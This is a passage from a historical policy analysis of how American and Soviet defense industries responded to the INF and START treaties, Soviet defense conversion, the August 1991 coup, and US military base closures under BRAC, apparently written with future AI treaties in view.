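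Investors reacted mildly. Aviation Week (1987) reported that the treaty kept aerospace shares from rising as fast as the rest of the market the week it was signed. Wall Street analysts still recommended Martin Marietta because of its space programs and recent contracts. The magazine also reported that defense analysts expected the treaty to speed up a race in advanced conventional weapons, and titled its editorial "Beating Swords into Swords?" In August 1988, Martin Marietta's Orlando operation won $122 million from the Army for laser-guided anti-tank shells, which the treaty did not cover.

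Missile makers did lay off workers, but the layoffs tracked the defense budget rather than the treaty. General Dynamics and Hughes Aircraft, another missile maker, both cut thousands of jobs after defense contracts peaked in 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hughes Agrees to Buy Convair Missile Units*. Because the treaty was signed that year, the cuts could be mistaken for its effect, but Convair's Tomahawk program alone still employed 2,000 people in 1991. The timing also weakens the argument that the companies didn't object because the defense budget was large. They had plenty of work in 1987, but *Aviation Week* was already calling the outlook for defense spending uncertain, and a company that expected cuts might have defended each program harder.

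Company statements about the treaty are scarce, and the most favorable were made later. Martin Marietta's Pershing project director told Orlando Memory, a local history project, that trading the missile for the Soviet SS-20 was "a big deal" and that he had not realized how important the Pershing II was. His recollection is poor evidence of how managers felt in 1987, because being proud of a canceled weapon is easier after the Cold War has ended well.

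On November 24, 1987, two weeks before the signing, Reagan visited Martin Marietta's plant near Denver, which was working on SDI, his missile defense program. He praised the coming treaty to more than 3,000 employees and promised that SDI would "not be traded away" (Reagan Library, 1987). There is no evidence that Martin Marietta had withheld support for the treaty, although the visit looks like a side payment. The SDI contract it had just won was worth $10.8 million, about 0.2 percent of its yearly sales. The White House also had its own reason for the visit. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan hoped to use fears about losing missiles in Europe to build support for SDI.

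In *How Boycott and Divestment Campaigns Helped Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, Wallis partly credits consumers and investors who put pressure on weapons companies with ending the 1980s arms race. Wallis directs a group that campaigns for a ban on nuclear weapons and so has an interest in showing that such methods work. The companies stood to lose so little from the treaty that this alone could explain their silence. Public protest had a clearer effect through European governments, which had to win over hostile voters before they could accept the missiles.

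### The opponents and the Senate vote

The treaty's opponents were mostly conservatives who worried about Soviet cheating and the defense of Europe. Three Republican presidential candidates opposed it. According to Time's *An Offer They Can Refuse*, Jack Kemp wanted Moscow to comply with its earlier agreements first, Pat Robertson wanted it to give up its empire, and Pierre du Pont called the deal a "bad treaty". General Bernard Rogers, who had recently commanded NATO's forces, argued that removing the missiles would make nuclear deterrence in Europe less credible. Paul Nitze, who had led the campaign against SALT II but was now Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, answered critics like Rogers by pointing to the other nuclear weapons and the 300,000 American troops that would remain.

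Senators could cause trouble for the treaty without defeating it. One proposal would have delayed the destruction of the last quarter of the missiles until the Soviet Union lost its advantage in conventional forces. Others would have required stricter verification. Some senators wanted to see the full negotiating record first, because the Reagan administration had recently used the record of the ABM Treaty to justify reinterpreting it. Arkin and colleagues listed these issues in December 1987, and none of them concerned jobs or contracts, though senators probably would not have admitted to such a motive.

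The nearest thing to a test vote came on September 24, 1987, when Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina offered an amendment calling for "unquestionable" verification and for the Soviet Union to reverse its violations of the ABM Treaty. It got 28 votes, six short of the 34 that can block a treaty. Only five senators voted against the treaty itself and two did not vote, so at least 21 of the amendment's supporters must have voted for the treaty.

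The treaty's terms made it easier for conservatives to support. The Soviet Union gave up at least 1,595 deployed warheads, about four times as many as the 396 given up by the United States. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in 1981, when many commentators thought Moscow would never agree, so a conservative senator who voted no in 1988 was rejecting what a conservative president had asked for. Henry Kissinger also argued that European voters no longer supported the missiles, so rejecting the treaty was "not an option". If he was right, defeating the treaty might not have saved General Dynamics' orders, because the Air Force needed countries willing to host the missiles.

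Reagan's sponsorship is a good explanation for the Senate margin but not a very good one for the companies' behavior. Contractors do not seem to have fought SALT II either, which Carter sponsored. The two treaties were alike in threatening little of the companies' future income.

### Soviet inspectors at the gate

Verification placed more demands on the companies than the ban did. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk, near the Urals, had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two missiles' lower stages looked almost the same, so American negotiators insisted on stationing inspectors outside the plant and offered access to an American factory in return. A senior official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987) said Soviet negotiators "thought we were just bluffing".

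Secretary of State George Shultz would not publicly name the American plants until officials had notified the companies and the local members of Congress. Officials may have consulted the companies privately earlier, but the sequence suggests that nobody thought the government needed the companies' consent.

Permanent monitoring took place at Hercules Plant No. 1 in Magna, where the first 22 Soviet inspectors arrived on July 2, 1988. Contractors surrounded the 185-acre site with a double chain-link fence nine feet high and two miles long. Between 400 and 500 vehicles entered and left each week, and any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile or its longest stage had to use a single road. Up to 30 inspectors could live nearby, patrol the fence and stop vehicles whose cargo was larger than a Pershing II first stage, but they could not enter the production areas. Hercules trained all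 its employees and senior managers in the treaty and in security. The American general in charge of inspections praised the company's "cooperation" after what the Federation of American Scientists calls a difficult start, though the federation does not explain the difficulty.

General Dynamics faced surprise inspections, with four hours' notice before a ten-person Soviet team entered Plant 19, a San Diego complex of 1.6 million square feet. George Roos, the executive responsible, thought the visits "could be real bad news if improperly handled", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets at Convair Plant Are Given Red Carpet Treatment*. He took Russian lessons, sent employees on a course about Soviet affairs and decided to treat the inspectors as honored guests, who were given charcoal-broiled swordfish and San Diego Zoo T-shirts.

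The inspection terms protected General Dynamics. The Pentagon reimbursed its costs, and inspectors could look only at objects within dimensions that the treaty specified. If the company refused to open a box, an American took two photographs with a Soviet-owned camera, which resolved the dispute for the time being. Production continued during the second and third visits. The company also had little room to refuse the inspections, because the government that had agreed to them was its main customer for missiles.

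Another contractor earned money from verification. Hughes Technical Services won a $1.8 million contract in June 1988 to operate the American equipment at Votkinsk, and could supply up to 23 of the 30 inspectors there. The most complicated device, CargoScan, made radiographic images of railcars to show which missile was inside. CargoScan was late, and Helms and other hawks cited the delay as proof that nobody could verify peace, according to The Moscow Times (2015). The Americans got it working after a dispute with Soviet officials over how it would operate.

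Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty and the later treaties on long-range weapons. Negotiators had to protect commercial secrets and limit costs and disruption, and Baker judged that they had managed these problems. The INF Treaty was an easy first test, because it covered only about 4 percent of the two arsenals. Permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk gate ended in May 2001, thirteen years before the United States first formally accused Russia of breaking the treaty, in 2014, over a new ground-launched cruise missile.

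Contractors were ready when the limit ended. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would leave the treaty. In the next three months, the Pentagon arranged more than $1.1 billion in new missile contracts with six mainly American companies, according to a report by two anti-nuclear groups described in Shephard Media's *Missile contracts surge as US exits arms treaty*. Raytheon received the most, about $537 million. But large missile contracts usually take longer than three months to prepare, so many of these were probably under way before the announcement.

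## The Soviet defense industry under Gorbachev, 1985 to 1992

Soviet weapons makers were part of the government and had no senators to lobby or election campaigns to fund. One of their agencies sat on the body that prepared Soviet negotiating positions, a privilege Lockheed and Boeing never had. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in March 1985, still overruled military and industrial opponents on the two main nuclear treaties of his time in office. He had much less success when he told the industry to make civilian goods. The Soviet case may be relevant to AI companies in China, which also work under a one-party government, although most are private.

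### Power without lobbyists

Several ministries ran the industry, each with its own factories and design bureaus. The ministry of general machine-building, despite its generic name, was responsible for missiles and spacecraft. Its minister in the 1980s was Oleg Baklanov, according to The Moscow Times (2021). A Military-Industrial Commission in the cabinet oversaw these ministries, and secretaries of the Communist Party's Central Committee supervised defense for the party. Baklanov later became one of those secretaries while also holding a senior government post.

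Much of the industry's power came from its place in the economic plan. Western experts thought the industry accounted for about 30 percent of Soviet production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Ax to Soviet Military* (1991). It had priority for raw materials, and many mines, steel mills and state farms supplied it with their entire output. It also employed most of the country's best engineers, many of them at secret sites that Russians called "post office boxes". Some cities depended on a single military plant. *Back into the Future, Or Cold War Lessons for Russia* describes how planners kept adding to the list of materials reserved for war because nuclear weapons and missiles needed new alloys and rare-earth metals.

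Soviet manufacturers largely told the armed forces which weapons they would get, how many and when, whereas the Pentagon chooses among competing firms. In *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines (1995) concluded from interviews with retired officers, officials and factory managers that the industrialists had more say than the General Staff, especially over quantities. In 1991 he told the Los Angeles Times that about three-quarters of the Defense Council, which set military policy, came from industry.

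Vitaly Kataev, a senior party official for the defense industry, said that the defense minister and the party secretaries for defense and military industry made the decision on the SS-20, the main Soviet missile later abolished by the INF Treaty, by themselves. According to Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, they took no expert advice but were under heavy pressure from the design bureaus and factories. Dmitry Ustinov, the defense minister from 1976, had spent his career managing military industry and became a marshal within months of his appointment. One general said that the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

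Officers had reasons to blame the factories for a buildup that had helped ruin the country. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* calls the people interviewed "unhappy Cold Warriors". Kataev is a better witness here because he came from the industry's side. Alexander (1990), in *Perestroika and Change in Soviet Weapons Acquisition*, found that weapons development and production had been consistent with Soviet military doctrine since the 1930s. That finding is compatible with blaming the factories if doctrine called for a type of missile and the factories built more than the generals needed.

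Hines also found that Soviet weapons production responded little to American actions. If he was right, American restraint alone would not have slowed the factories. Only an order from the Soviet leadership could have done that, and a treaty gave the leadership a reason to issue one.

### The Big Five

The defense industry influenced arms control through a commission known as the Big Five. In *The Big Five*, Savel'yev and Detinov (1995), who had both taken part in the commission's work, date it to 1969 and say the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, used it to supervise the negotiations. Its five members were the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry, the Defense Ministry, the KGB and the Military-Industrial Commission, which represented the weapons makers. A lower body, which CNA (2024) calls the Little Five, coordinated the agencies' positions before senior officials decided.

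From 1989, Nazarkin led the Soviet delegation in the talks on START, the treaty that reduced long-range nuclear weapons. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), he writes that every instruction he received had first gone through the five agencies, and that he found their arguments as difficult as the ones with the Americans. He still thought the system was necessary because each agency knew about a different part of the country's security.

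A Soviet demand that both countries promise to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years held up START for years. Nazarkin suspected that military and industrial officials were behind it, and guessed that they thought ten years was long enough to develop missiles that could get through an American defense. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze dropped the demand in September 1989. Nazarkin admitted that he did not know who had come up with it, so this is only a possible case of industry shaping a Soviet position at an early stage.

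The commission let the industry argue its case but not stop the general secretary, who could reject the commission's advice or make a concession before it had agreed to one.

### The SS-23

In April 1987, Gorbachev agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviet Army called the Oka, in the INF Treaty. The Oka had flown 400 kilometers in tests, which was below the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometers, so it was nominally exempt. Secretary of State George Shultz insisted on including it and said that the United States would otherwise have to deploy similar missiles in Europe. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze agreed in principle on April 13, and Gorbachev confirmed the concession the next day.

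Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, normally attended such meetings and strongly opposed giving up the Oka. This time Gorbachev invited him only for the later part, when the conversation had moved on to long-range weapons. Newspaper reports then made it look as if Akhromeyev had been there throughout and approved. Shevardnadze repeated this version in his memoirs, but the transcripts contradict it.

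Defense Minister Sergey Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". A few weeks later Mathias Rust, a West German amateur pilot, flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed near Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov and other senior officers who opposed him. *Gorbachev and the Military*, an October 1987 assessment by the CIA's Directorate of Intelligence, held that the party had been tightening its control over the military since Gorbachev took office. The flight therefore probably made the dismissals easier without causing them.

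Officers continued to object at party meetings until their superiors threatened party discipline. The leadership took about six months to make the military accept the decision, and some officers never signed. When the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, held a hearing on the treaty in February 1988, every witness, including Akhromeyev, endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact to Free Troops, Save $80 Million, Soviet Military Says*. Given the earlier threats of discipline, the endorsements are weak evidence of what the officers thought.

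The military's case was also weaker than it seemed. Savranskaya and Blanton found papers in Kataev's archive for a meeting of the Big Five on October 16, 1987. The papers list the range of a modified Oka as up to 600 kilometers. In them, officials advised against telling the Americans and suggested extending the ban down to 400 kilometers, so that it would cover the planned American successor to the Lance missile. The treaty kept the limit of 500 kilometers, and the Soviet Union had to destroy 239 Okas.

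Some Russian experts believe Moscow traded the Oka for an American promise not to build the new Lance. Chekov (2024), in *Five Years without the INF Treaty*, shows that Washington never accepted that there was such a deal. When Gorbachev complained in May 1989 that the Americans were still developing the missile, an American diplomat who had taken part in the 1987 talks replied that the two sides had not discussed a replacement for Lance. NATO postponed deployment later that month, and Washington ended the program in 1990. Chekov attributes both decisions to Soviet troop cuts and the changes in Eastern Europe. The Russian military and arms industry resented the loss of the Oka long afterwards.

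Nearly everyone known to have fought to keep the Oka was an officer or a diplomat. The missile's designers knew that it could fly farther than its tested range, but Savranskaya and Blanton do not describe them or the factory as lobbying to keep it. The Oka is therefore better evidence that Gorbachev could overcome opposition from his generals than from their suppliers.

### Troop cuts, a radar and START

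On December 7, 1988, Gorbachev announced cuts of about half a million men in the Soviet armed forces. Akhromeyev had himself proposed radical nuclear disarmament in 1985, partly because it would have left the Soviet Union with more conventional forces than NATO. Gorbachev's cuts undermined that plan. Because the cuts were unilateral, opponents had no long negotiation in which to delay them.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar was about compliance with an old treaty, the ABM Treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built this one deep inside Siberia, and American officials complained about it for years. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it, so the builders lost a nearly finished project.

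Baklanov's opposition to START is the clearest case of a defense industry leader trying to stop a treaty. On March 30, 1990, the Big Five met, with Nazarkin present, to discuss how to count the weapons on bombers. Baklanov, by then the party secretary for defense, questioned whether the country needed the treaty at all. The meeting ended with compromise instructions for the negotiators, but Baklanov sent Gorbachev a separate opinion saying that START would damage Soviet security.

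A few days later the Washington Post published a long article that dwelt on Soviet concessions in the talks. Baklanov presented it as proof that even Americans thought the treaty served only their interests, and again tried to have the negotiations stopped. Gorbachev overruled him. Nazarkin is hardly neutral, since he led the talks that Baklanov was trying to end, but Baklanov's part in the coup the next year makes the account easy to believe.

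Baklanov had a point about the terms. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that START reflected Washington's idea of nuclear stability and helped tip the balance against Moscow. The treaty cut the heavy SS-18 missiles, which had no American equivalent, from 308 to 154. It also counted all bombs and short-range missiles on a bomber as a single warhead, which favored the side with more and better-placed bombers. Nazarkin himself thought this rule was the biggest Soviet concession.

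The industry did protect some of its work. The Soviet Union was developing a new mobile missile, and American negotiators, who apparently knew about it from intelligence, tried to define a "new type" so that the missile would fall under the rules for existing ones. Soviet military specialists prevented this by bargaining over throw-weight and missile dimensions, so the project survived even though Baklanov could not stop START.

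### Konversiya

Defense conversion (*konversiya*) became government policy in 1988. The Soviet Union had already converted its defense industry successfully once, after the Second World War. The armed forces shrank from 11 million to 2.7 million, and weapons fell to 3.3 percent of industrial output, less than half their share in 1940. But Stalin's government also restored the prewar system for mobilizing industry, so the factories could return to making weapons when it wanted.

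The planners' new target was for civilian goods to rise from about 40 percent of defense plants' output to 60 percent by 1995, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *From Guns To Butterfingers*. This share is a poor measure of conversion because a plant could reach it without cutting military production. A plant making 60 million rubles' worth of military goods and 40 million of civilian goods a year could meet the target by shifting 20 million rubles of output from military to civilian goods, or by raising civilian output to 90 million and leaving military output unchanged.

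| | Military output | Civilian output | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before conversion | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| The plant moves a third of its military work to civilian goods | 40 | 60 | 60% |
| The plant keeps all its military work and adds civilian goods | 60 | 90 | 60% |
| Both kinds of work collapse | 20 | 30 | 60% |

Only the second row shows what most people mean by conversion. In the third row the plant has given up nothing, and in the fourth it has lost half its output.

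The leadership then told the plants what to make, including equipment for growing more food, fighting AIDS and restoring the environment. Gorbachev relied on the heads of the defense industry to carry out the program, although they had the most to lose from it. *Conversion of Military Industry to Civilian Production in the USSR* (1992), written for the Pentagon, concluded that the policy was meant to preserve as much of the defense complex as possible, especially its research, skilled workers and managers. The plants could easily go back to making weapons, and the conversion wasted money.

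Many plants had neither a suitable product nor a customer. Yuri Andreyev, who worked for a committee that promoted conversion, said managers came to him with workshops full of land mines that the Defense Ministry no longer wanted. He told them to make something else, even pens and pencils. The advice was reasonable, but a factory designed for mines may only be able to make pencils at a high cost. Defense managers had never needed to set realistic prices or study a market, and many of the American firms that tried conversion in the 1990s had the same weakness.

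The government also lacked the money to retool the factories. In 1991 it estimated that this would cost at least 40 billion rubles, or $22 billion at the commercial exchange rate. Developing new products, retraining workers and paying unemployment benefits would cost billions more. About 15 million people worked in the military and its supporting industries, and officials feared that quick cuts would ruin whole cities.

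The results of conversion are hard to measure. The Military-Industrial Commission, which was in charge of conversion and had reason to show progress, reported that the Defense Ministry had reduced weapons purchases by 29 percent in three years. Richard Ericson, an economist at Columbia University, said that the defense complex had grown, because two civilian ministries, which made medical equipment and machinery for the food industry, had come under military control. Both statements could be true. Moving a civilian factory into a defense ministry raises the civilian share of that ministry's output even if no weapons plant is converted.

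There is no reliable count of the jobs that moved from military to civilian work. In *Measuring Defense Conversion in Russian Industry*, Earle and Komarov found remarkably little quantitative information and noted that even specialists such as Julian Cooper and Clifford Gaddy had to piece together estimates from scraps in official reports. The evidence of failure therefore comes mostly from managers, officials and outside experts, who agreed more about the problems than about the numbers.

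### The coup of August 1991

On August 18, 1991, a group of officials went to Gorbachev's holiday home in Crimea and asked him to support a state of emergency. He refused, and a committee of eight took power anyway, but the coup collapsed within days. Baklanov was one of the eight, and *The August Coup*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes him as the leadership's most important representative of the military-industrial complex.

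Some Russians immediately blamed the defense industry for the coup. A newspaper counted six of the eight plotters as the industry's servants, including the defense minister and the head of an association of state-owned plants. Vladimir Prokhratilov, a journalist who advised the Russian government, called the coup "a putsch by the military-industrial complex". This explanation suited him because he was working for Boris Yeltsin's side, which had just defeated the plotters and wanted to sell off the defense plants.

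Others had at least as large a part in the August 1991 coup attempt. The ringleader appears to have been KGB head Vladimir Kryuchkov, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995). Defense Minister Dmitry Yazov, by his own account and that of his associates, joined mainly to prevent the signing, planned for August 20, of a new union treaty that would have moved power from Moscow to the Soviet republics.

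Arms control was probably a grievance behind the August 1991 coup rather than its cause. Baklanov had been fighting START for more than a year, and Gorbachev had signed it on July 31, less than three weeks before the coup. But the union treaty explains the coup's timing much better, because neither country had ratified START and its opponents still had time to stop it.

It also threatened the industry more directly. In 1990 the republics had begun claiming authority over military plants on their territory, and a weaker central government would have found it harder to keep those plants. A missile ministry could survive fewer orders for one type of missile, but not the loss of its factories. Baklanov therefore had an industrial motive for the coup, even if he was not thinking about START at the time.

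An earlier dispute also suggests that the industry cared more about its place in the economy than about treaties. In the autumn of 1990 Gorbachev backed a 500-day plan to move to a market economy, which would have ended the defense plants' privileges, but then abandoned it without explanation. Georgy Arbatov, a leading advocate of defense cuts, believed that the heads of the industry had persuaded and pressured him to drop it. If Arbatov was right, they defeated an economic reform months before they failed to stop START.

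### After the orders stopped

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and most of its defense industry passed to Russia. In 1992 Yeltsin's government sharply cut weapons orders. The central planning that had guaranteed materials to the plants was also disappearing. Yeltsin's advisers had proposed selling many plants at once and ending all subsidies after about 18 months. Conservative factory directors were already demanding more state money before the Soviet Union dissolved.

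Russia passed a law on conversion but did not pay for it. The original 1994 budget contained nothing for the program, and the sum that parliament added after intense lobbying was far too small, according to The Moscow Times' *The Conversion Crisis*. The draft 1995 budget left the program out again. Plant managers did not know whether the state wanted them to convert, privatize or close. By then the industry was lobbying parliament for money, much as American contractors did, but from a far weaker position.

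Some plants and institutes looked for foreign partners. BICC, a research center in Bonn, examined joint ventures that ranged from work with research institutes to factories that changed their entire output. Governments worried that weapons scientists whom the defense industry could no longer pay might sell their skills to countries that wanted nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. To prevent this, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave such scientists grants for civilian research. The grants were not a side payment for accepting arms control, because the main treaties were already signed and the scientists had no power to block them.

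## Closing military bases, 1988 to 2005

Between 1988 and 2005 the United States decided to close 121 major military bases. In the decade before that it had closed almost none, because members of Congress could protect the bases in their districts. Then Congress agreed to a procedure that put the bases on a single list, which it had to accept or reject as a whole. A base belongs to the government, unlike a private missile plant, but both support local jobs that legislators want to keep. The closures therefore show one way a government can overcome that kind of resistance.

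### The deadlock after 1977

For most of American history, presidents opened and closed bases with little challenge. In the 1960s and 1970s the Pentagon closed many that dated from the Second World War, and in 1977 Congress passed a law to slow the closures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law required the Pentagon to study each major closure at length, report to Congress and wait before proceeding. Opponents could also sue, arguing that a study was inadequate or had neglected the environment.

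Closures remained legal, but the law gave each base's defenders the time and means to fight them, and in practice it stopped the Pentagon from closing major domestic bases. A base's jobs are concentrated in one place, so it has fewer defenders in Congress than a missile with suppliers in thirty states, but those defenders have more to lose.

By 1988 the defense secretary and the armed services committees had negotiated a way around the deadlock. Congress authorized one round of closures under an independent commission. Congress revised the rules in 1990 for three more rounds, and again for a fifth, held in 2005.

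### How a base closes

The procedure is called Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC). Realignment means moving units or work away from a base that stays open. The 1988 round used a simpler version, but the later ones followed these steps:

1. Congress passes a law that authorizes a round.
2. The Pentagon compares its bases with a long-term plan for the size of the armed forces and draws up a list. Military value, such as a base's usefulness for training, comes first. Savings and the effect on the local economy count for less.
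3. An independent commission reviews the list, usually for about four months. The president appoints its members in consultation with congressional leaders and with the Senate's consent. The commission visits bases and holds public hearings, and it can change the list if the defense secretary departed substantially from the criteria.
4. The president approves the whole list or returns it to the commission. If he never sends a list to Congress, the round ends.
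5. Congress has 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. If it does nothing, the closures become binding, and the Pentagon must start them within two years and finish within six.

The commission reported on September 8, 2005, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2006), and the list took effect two months later, on November 9.

A joint resolution needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Since the president has just approved the list, its opponents would probably have to override a veto. If every senator votes, 34 are enough to uphold the veto and let the closures proceed, whereas in a treaty vote the same number can block the treaty. All five lists took effect.

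### Why members let the package pass

In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 have a base in their district. The Pentagon wants to close ten of these bases. Each closure would cost the surrounding district $10 million a year in lost pay and save taxpayers $20 million a year, or $200,000 for each of the 100 districts.

If the bases come up one at a time, the first member to face a closure asks colleagues for help keeping the base open. Helping costs each colleague's district only $200,000 a year, and each colleague can expect the same help, worth nearly $10 million, if their own base comes up next. The 60 members with bases are a majority, so they can keep all ten open, even though each closure would save twice as much as it cost.

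Now suppose the ten bases are on one list that nobody can amend. If all ten close, every district saves $2 million a year. The ten districts that lose a base are still $8 million worse off each, but the other 90 are each $2 million better off. The ten members have little to trade, because a colleague can't vote to save one base and close the rest, and the 50 members whose bases are not on the list no longer need their help. The ten can vote no, tell their voters they fought, and lose by 90 to 10. Under the real rules, the other 90 don't have to vote for the closures, because the list takes effect unless Congress acts.

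In the same example, members with bases might also agree to the procedure. Before the list appears, each of the 60 has a one-in-six chance of losing a base. The expected loss is one-sixth of $10 million, or about $1.7 million a year, slightly less than the $2 million the district would save. Real politicians probably fear losing a base more than this average implies, but most can expect to keep theirs, and the others can blame the commission.

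### What the five rounds cost and saved

The first four rounds led to 97 major closures, according to GAO's *Military Base Closures* (2005), and GAO's *Military Bases* (2013) counts another 24 from the 2005 round. The costs and savings below come from GAO's *Base Realignment and Closure* (2022), and the savings are the Pentagon's own estimates.

| Round | Pentagon's first cost estimate | Spent by September 2020 | Estimated savings per year |
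|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $3.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 1991 | $5.6 billion | $7.6 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 1993 | $8.2 billion | $8.7 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 1995 | $6.1 billion | $8.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 2005 | $18.3 billion | $35.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| All rounds | $41.7 billion | $64.5 billion | $12.0 billion |

The first four rounds cost about $4.7 billion more than the Pentagon had first estimated. Environmental cleanup and the upkeep of empty sites cost almost $13 billion in those rounds, and the first estimates had left out most of the cleanup. The 2005 round cost $17.6 billion more than estimated, and cleanup and upkeep account for less than $1.5 billion of that.

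Construction was the main reason for the 2005 increase. The Pentagon used the round to reorganize the armed forces as well as shed unneeded property, and it planned to move about 125,000 people. Many needed new buildings, and construction costs rose from an expected $13.2 billion to $24.5 billion. The commission had expected the round to be worth about $36 billion over twenty years, after subtracting costs and allowing for the delay before savings arrive. GAO's *Military Base Realignments and Closures* (2012) put the figure at $9.9 billion, 72 percent lower, and found that 75 of the 182 recommendations would probably lose money over the period.

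Even in the earlier rounds, combined savings did not exceed combined costs until 1998, ten years after the first law. By the end of fiscal year 2003, the Pentagon had saved an estimated $52.2 billion and spent $23.3 billion, for a net gain of $28.9 billion.

These savings are mostly money that the Pentagon did not have to spend on guarding, heating and staffing bases, so they do not appear directly in any account. The estimates leave out some federal aid to communities, which overstates the savings, but they also count cleanup as a cost of closure, which understates them because the government would have had to pay for it anyway. According to GAO, 47 percent of the yearly savings in the Pentagon's original proposals for the 2005 round came from eliminating military jobs. Cutting those jobs saves money only if the armed forces shrink, and in 2005 they were growing.

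In 2022 GAO judged the estimate of $12 billion in yearly savings out of date, and Pentagon officials admitted that they no longer had complete records of how their predecessors had calculated it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, which campaigns against wasteful spending, estimates that savings averaged $13.8 billion a year from 2012 to 2023, adjusted for inflation. The early rounds almost certainly saved money, but the exact amount is unknown.

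### Help for the towns

Communities near a closing base usually set up a local redevelopment authority to plan what will replace the base. The Pentagon's Office of Economic Adjustment pays for much of the planning. The military doesn't have to follow the plan but must give it considerable weight when disposing of the land.

By September 2004, federal agencies had spent about $1.9 billion on communities and people affected by the first four rounds, roughly $14,500 for each civilian job lost on the bases. The largest share, $760 million, helped turn military airfields into civilian ones. Another $611 million went mainly to infrastructure and demolition, $280 million to planning and $223 million to retraining workers.

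Cheap land may have been worth more to communities than the grants. Other federal agencies get first choice of unneeded property. Local governments can then get land for parks, schools or airports at little or no cost, and redevelopment authorities can get it free or below market value if they use it to create jobs. The Pentagon expected to earn $4.7 billion from land in the first four rounds but took in about $595 million. GAO attributes the shortfall mainly to changes in law and policy that favored the communities. If the original estimate was realistic, the government gave up about $4.1 billion, more than twice what it spent on aid.

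By the time this help arrived, the towns had no power to block the closures, so it was not a side payment for their consent, though it resembles one. It may have made members of Congress more willing to authorize the next round, but the audits don't test this.

Pollution caused the longest delays. Fuel, solvents and unexploded shells had contaminated many bases, and the military had to make the land safe for its new use. By September 2004 the Pentagon had handed over 72 percent of the 504,000 unneeded acres from the first four rounds. Leases brought the share in use to 90 percent. Most of the rest was waiting for cleanup.

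The Pentagon expects to finish cleaning up the last site from the 1993 round of base closures in 2084. It expects to monitor the remaining contamination indefinitely at 889 sites across all five rounds. In 2020 it estimated that it still needed about $7 billion for the work, and the discovery of toxic firefighting chemicals in groundwater was raising that estimate.

### Pease, Eaker and Castle

The Pentagon counted 129,649 civilian jobs lost on 73 major bases in the first four rounds of closures. By October 2003, new employers on the same sites had created 92,921 jobs, or 72 percent as many. Only 25 of the 73 bases had gained at least as many jobs as they had lost. The Mare Island shipyard in California had lost 7,567 jobs and gained 1,363.

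Pease Air Force Base in New Hampshire, one of the great successes, lost 400 civilian jobs and gained 5,124. Pease is about an hour's drive from Boston and had an airfield that civilians could use. Eaker Air Force Base, in a rural part of Arkansas, lost 777 jobs and gained 493. In the first seven months of 2004, unemployment in the surrounding county averaged 13.0 percent, against 5.8 percent nationally.

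Eaker's closure may not have caused that unemployment. Castle Air Force Base in California had gained almost twice as many jobs as it lost, yet its county still had unemployment of 15.8 percent. A few hundred jobs on a former base cannot make up for a weak economy, and GAO found that a community's recovery depended heavily on the strength of the national and regional economy.

Most communities affected by closures did reasonably well. In 2004, 43 of 62 had unemployment at or below the national rate, although fewer than half had faster income growth than the country as a whole. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, communities with major closures in the 2005 round also did at least as well as the national average over the next ten years. These comparisons do not show how the communities would have done if their bases had stayed open. The job count also leaves out the military personnel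 who left and the shops that lost their customers.

### Shrinking budgets and the refusal of a sixth round

Arms control treaties had little to do with these closures. The first four rounds took place as the Cold War ended and the armed forces and their budgets shrank, leaving the Pentagon with more bases than it needed. The ABM Treaty allowed even the North Dakota missile defense site that Congress forced to close in 1976. BRAC is therefore much better evidence about how to distribute cuts that a government has already decided to make than about how to win support for a treaty that would cause them.

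The Pentagon was also closing its own property. This included large industrial sites, such as naval shipyards and aircraft repair depots, whose work the government could move elsewhere. BRAC gave the Pentagon no power to close a plant that belonged to Lockheed or Boeing.

The procedure depends on Congress agreeing in advance to limit its own power, which it has refused to do since 2005. The Pentagon asked for a new round in every budget request from fiscal year 2013 to 2018, and Congress rejected each request. Annual defense laws have regularly banned new rounds. As of May 2025, the Pentagon had not asked again, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025).

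The cost of the 2005 round is probably part of the reason. If the savings in the invented example fell by 72 percent, as the value of that round did, each district would gain $560,000 a year, far less than the $1.7 million that a member with a base risks on average. That member would have good reason to vote against another round, even though the procedure worked as before.

In 2017 the Pentagon argued for a new round of closures by telling Congress that about a fifth of its infrastructure was unnecessary, but congressional auditors found its method too inaccurate to give a reasonable estimate. Congress provided about $1.06 billion more than the Pentagon requested for bases closed in earlier rounds between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, mainly to speed up cleanup.

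In 2018 Congress allowed closures without a commission if the state's governor proposed them and local governments agreed, but no state had asked for a closure by April 2019.

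## Helping defense firms and workers move to civilian work in the 1990s

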